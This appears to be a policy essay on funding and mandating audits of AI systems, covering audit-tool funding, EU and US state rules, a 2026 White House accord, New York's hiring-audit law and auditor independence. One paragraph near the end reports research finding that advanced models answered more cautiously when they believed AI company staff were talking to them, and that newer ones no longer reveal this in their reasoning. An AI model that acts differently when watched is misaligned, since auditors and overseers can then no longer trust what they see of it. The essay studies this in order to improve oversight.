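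Open software often gets funding only after a disaster. In 2014 researchers discovered Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read secrets from the memory of web servers. A large share of the world's secure websites relied on OpenSSL, but the project had been receiving only about $2,000 a year in donations. Large technology companies then pledged several million dollars for neglected open software. An explanation library such as LIME is unlikely to fail so visibly, since hardly anyone would notice if it gave misleading reasons for refused loans.

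A company that owns an inspection tool can shut it down. Journalists used Meta's CrowdTangle to see which posts were spreading on Facebook. Meta closed it in August 2024 and offered a replacement that most newsrooms could not use.

| Source of money | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation grants | Mozilla's fellowship for audit tooling | Does not depend on the companies under audit | Grants end, and funders prefer new projects |
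| Public funds | Inspect, from UK AISI | Can pay for upkeep over many years | A new government may have other priorities |
| Company sponsorship | Gemma Scope 2 and Petri | Brings engineers and computing power that outsiders lack | The company chooses what the tool covers and when to stop |
| Paid hosting | Services that store and search OpenTelemetry traces | Income grows with use | Paying customers want monitoring, not complaints |

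Tools that depend on a company's sponsorship can lose support when its priorities change, as when Google DeepMind gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Anthropic reduced this risk for Petri by handing it to Meridian Labs, but Meridian Labs still has to pay for the work. Public funders can support upkeep directly. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, for example, pays developers to maintain existing open software.

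Paid hosting is probably enough for the bank's traces, because the bank wants monitoring anyway. Nobody has an obvious commercial reason to maintain a shared set of test payslips or a public registry of findings. Those need public money or a compulsory fee on lenders. The fee would also stop lenders from leaving the cost to others.

### Duties in Europe

A legal duty can create demand for audit tools where customers don't. The EU's AI Act does this for high-risk systems, with rules that include the logging duties. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year to postpone them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts. A scoring model already in service when the rules start is exempt until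 its design changes significantly, so the bank has some reason to put version 4.2 into service before 2 December 2027 and avoid significant design changes after that.

The delay gives the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, more time to finish the supporting technical standards. Once the European Commission has published a reference to one of these standards, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching part of the law. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025. At that time, the two bodies hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Their programme includes a standard on logging, which could settle whether a lender must record the income figure its agent sent.

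Even when the rules apply, they won't require an outside audit of the bank's scoring model, because providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance. Authorities can later demand the documents and logs, so the Act creates a market for tools that produce them but little demand for outside auditors.

### Duties in American states

Three American states went further in 2026, with new laws for developers of the most advanced models. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on some of the laws, describes them in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Illinois's SB 315 requires these developers to commission an independent audit every year, and sets rules on what auditors can see, how long records must be kept and what must be made public.

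California passed two laws that prepare for such audits without requiring them. Under SB 813, a state agency will bring together working groups to set standards for "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. If the state defines an audit broadly, the ban could apply to a newspaper that sends a bank paired applications to test for bias. Newspapers have found some of the best-known cases of bias. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill early in 2027.

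According to the Transparency Coalition, NIST's voluntary framework is the only generally recognised one for managing AI risk that these states can build on. Illinois has therefore required audits before there is agreement on what they should contain.

### The White House Accord

At federal level, the companies have made promises instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

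1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But in the accord, the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and they commit to them regardless.

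*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies only "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

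The accord creates demand for audits, since six of the world's richest companies will soon be buying them. But under its four layers, auditors report their findings to the company's own board, and none of the layers includes publishing them. A company could therefore keep every promise in the accord without leaving anything a second auditor could check.

### New York's test of compulsory audits

New York City has the longest record of what happens when a law requires audits. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. Employers who use it must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on their websites and notify applicants. The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for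 women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software.

Few employers published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for these documents from 391 employers, as job seekers would. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices from 13. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched until November 2024 and collected 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants.

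The missing reports don't prove that employers broke the law, which applies only where the software's output replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor. Each employer decides whether its use of the software meets that test, so two companies that rent the same program can reach opposite conclusions. The students could therefore count the employers that complied but not those that didn't, a situation *Null Compliance* calls "null compliance".

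Employers with poor results also had a reason not to publish them. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 could invite a discrimination lawsuit, which can cost much more than the maximum fine for one violation, $1,500 a day or $547,500 a year. In the 13 different reports that the students found, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. Hiring software might be mostly fair, or employers with worse figures might not have published them.

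The published ratios may also be too high, because many applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, which gives a ratio of 0.84. Another 40 applicants don't state their sex, and 10 of them advance. If all 40 are women, the women's rate is 52 out of 140, or 37%, and the ratio falls to 0.74. Gerchick and colleagues found that most audits reported no ratio below the 0.8 threshold, but that many of the tools could fall below it after accounting for missing data.

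The researchers spent hundreds of hours finding reports because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers overwrote old reports by posting new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared before the team saved a copy. A public registry with a fixed format would have prevented most of these problems at little cost.

Enforcement was weak too. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review of the first two years by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, whose staff called enforcement "ineffective". The city department responsible waited for complaints, but when the comptroller's staff rang the city's hotline to make some, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 posted audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17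 potential problems in the same audits.

The department accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly and to ask for demonstrations of the software. DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement and advises employers to have lawyers review their audits. The firm sells that advice, but its account of the comptroller's figures is specific enough to check.

If a city applied the same law to lending, the bank could decide that its agent only assists a human and therefore publish nothing. If it did publish approval rates by sex and race, they would not show that the agent misreads fortnightly payslips.

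### Who pays the auditor

The dispute over independence intensified in September 2026, when Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators in its offices. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards.

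Anthropic pays Accenture directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks the money should come from a shared pool or from government, but that neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. If Accenture found Claude unsafe, it could therefore lose sales to its own clients as well as its fee from Anthropic.

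Anthropic replies that the evaluators make its accountability easier to verify without reducing it. It acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. That admission doesn't change what Accenture stands to lose.

Concern for their reputation does not always keep financial auditors honest. The Transparency Coalition argues that it does, citing Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron, but Andersen had the same reputation to protect when it approved them. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. The United States responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but the United States also set up a board to inspect the auditors' work,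 funded by a compulsory fee on companies.

The best evidence for a pool comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally hire the auditors who measure their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment in 2013 with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned the auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that other engineers would repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the shared fund. Repeating a measurement of chimney smoke is also much easier than repeating an assessment of an AI model.

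METR has no such commercial tie, since it relies on donations and OpenAI did not pay its investigators. But critics doubt that even an unpaid evaluator can be an effective check on a company while working in its offices. In September, before METR's team moved into Anthropic's offices, Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported several objections to the arrangement. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, warned that evaluators who go for drinks with the staff find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor who runs a consulting firm, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Both also distrusted Anthropic's right to redact reports. Aswad (2026), a lawyer, also questions in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful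 oversight.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answers that the company may redact material for security, legal privilege or trade secrets, but not because a finding is unfavourable. METR publishes its own judgement of whether a redaction matters. These rules deal with open censorship better than with friendship or the wish to be invited back, and METR's investigators at OpenAI acknowledged wanting to be invited back. But Chiodo himself says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and they can't question staff without getting to know them. Rotating the evaluators every year or two, and having a second team repeat part of their work, would preserve that access while weakening the attachments they form.

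Others would rely on accreditation, in which a recognised body checks an auditor's competence and impartiality. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the White House Accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the Accord's promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and outside review of auditors' work. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would gain from such rules.

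The accord has this gap regardless of who points it out, and a disclosure rule would cost little. Compulsory accreditation is harder to justify now, because an accrediting body has to test auditors against a standard of good work, and Krywko reports that none exists for AI audits. Accreditation would also favour large firms over the universities and newsrooms that audit without a company's permission. One compromise would be to require accreditation only for audits required by law and let everyone else investigate without it.

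Government evaluators also have conflicts of interest. A government that wants its country's AI companies to win may not welcome bad results. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the American government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### Objections to compulsory audits

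New York's experience supports the fear that audits become a formality. Employers could pay for a calculation, post the result and carry on as before. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people", and cites the New York law as an example of one too narrow to change much. A bank with an audit certificate on its website may find it easier to dismiss the applicant's complaint.

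But New York made choices that another law could avoid. It let employers decide whether the law applied to them, set no minimum result, kept no registry and barely checked the reports. A lending law could cover every automated refusal, have the regulator repeat a random sample of audits, and require the bank to fix what an auditor finds. In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly when they knew someone might check their work. However, regulators may not pay for enough checks, as New York's did not.

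Small firms have a different complaint, which is that audits cost them a larger share of their revenue. A €50,000 audit is trivial for a bank with €1 billion in revenue, but takes 5% of the revenue of a lender with €1 million. Desai warns that smaller firms could be unable to afford the process. Large companies could even welcome strict rules that keep smaller competitors out.

Lawmakers can limit the duty by size or risk. Illinois's requirement covers only developers of frontier models, and the EU's AI Act gives small companies simpler documentation and lower maximum fines. Exempting small lenders altogether would be a mistake, because a wrong refusal from a small lender harms an applicant just as much. It would be better for lenders to share tools. If 20 lenders rent the same agent, one audit of how it reads payslips could serve all of them, and each would only need to test its own settings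 and lending rules.

The third objection is that a law could make a weak method permanent. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct tests that reliably measure what assessors want. A method can also stop working as models change. In August 2026, Transluce reported that advanced models behaved slightly differently depending on who they believed was talking to them, and gave more cautious answers to employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer ones no longer do. A law that had told auditors to look for this in the reasoning would already be out of date.

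A law can require access, record-keeping, publication and an expiry date for each result without naming the test, and leave methods to a body that revises them. California's working groups follow this approach. Some commercial schemes already repeat their tests. One, which the American accountants' association AICPA offers with the certification company AIUC, retests AI agents every quarter. However, the companies with the most staff to send to meetings may end up writing the methods. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying shaped New York's definition of the software its law covers. Working groups should therefore publish their drafts and reserve paid places for people who represent applicants.

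### How browsers made public logs universal

Companies can be made to use a common tool without a law. A browser confirms a secure website's identity by checking its certificate. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and created false ones for Google and other sites. Somebody used them to spy on people in Iran. Google's engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs built on Merkle trees like those an auditor could use to check the bank's records. Anyone can search the logs for certificates issued in their name without permission.

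Companies that issue certificates had little reason to log them, since the logs would expose the companies' mistakes. Browser makers changed this by rejecting certificates that weren't in the logs, so a company that stayed out would have been selling certificates that triggered a warning for most people. Google's Chrome began with one premium type in 2015 and extended the rule to all new certificates issued after April 2018. Apple followed later that year, and Firefox in 2025.

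The check is quick. The log returns a signed receipt for each certificate, the website sends the receipt to the browser, and the browser verifies the signature. A few organisations pay to run the logs, including Google and the non-profit Let's Encrypt, which launched its log in 2019 with money from the certificate company Sectigo.

In lending, a credit bureau could do what browser makers did. Most lenders need its data, so it could refuse to supply any lender that didn't send the root of its decision log to an outside service every day. Public agencies and insurers could set similar conditions for the companies they buy from or insure. Software can automatically check the service's receipt for the root, but it can't judge whether an auditor asked the right questions. A credit bureau could therefore make tamper-evident logs standard among lenders without doing much to improve audits. It would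 also need a reason to impose the condition, since its paying customers are the lenders, whereas browser makers were protecting their own users.
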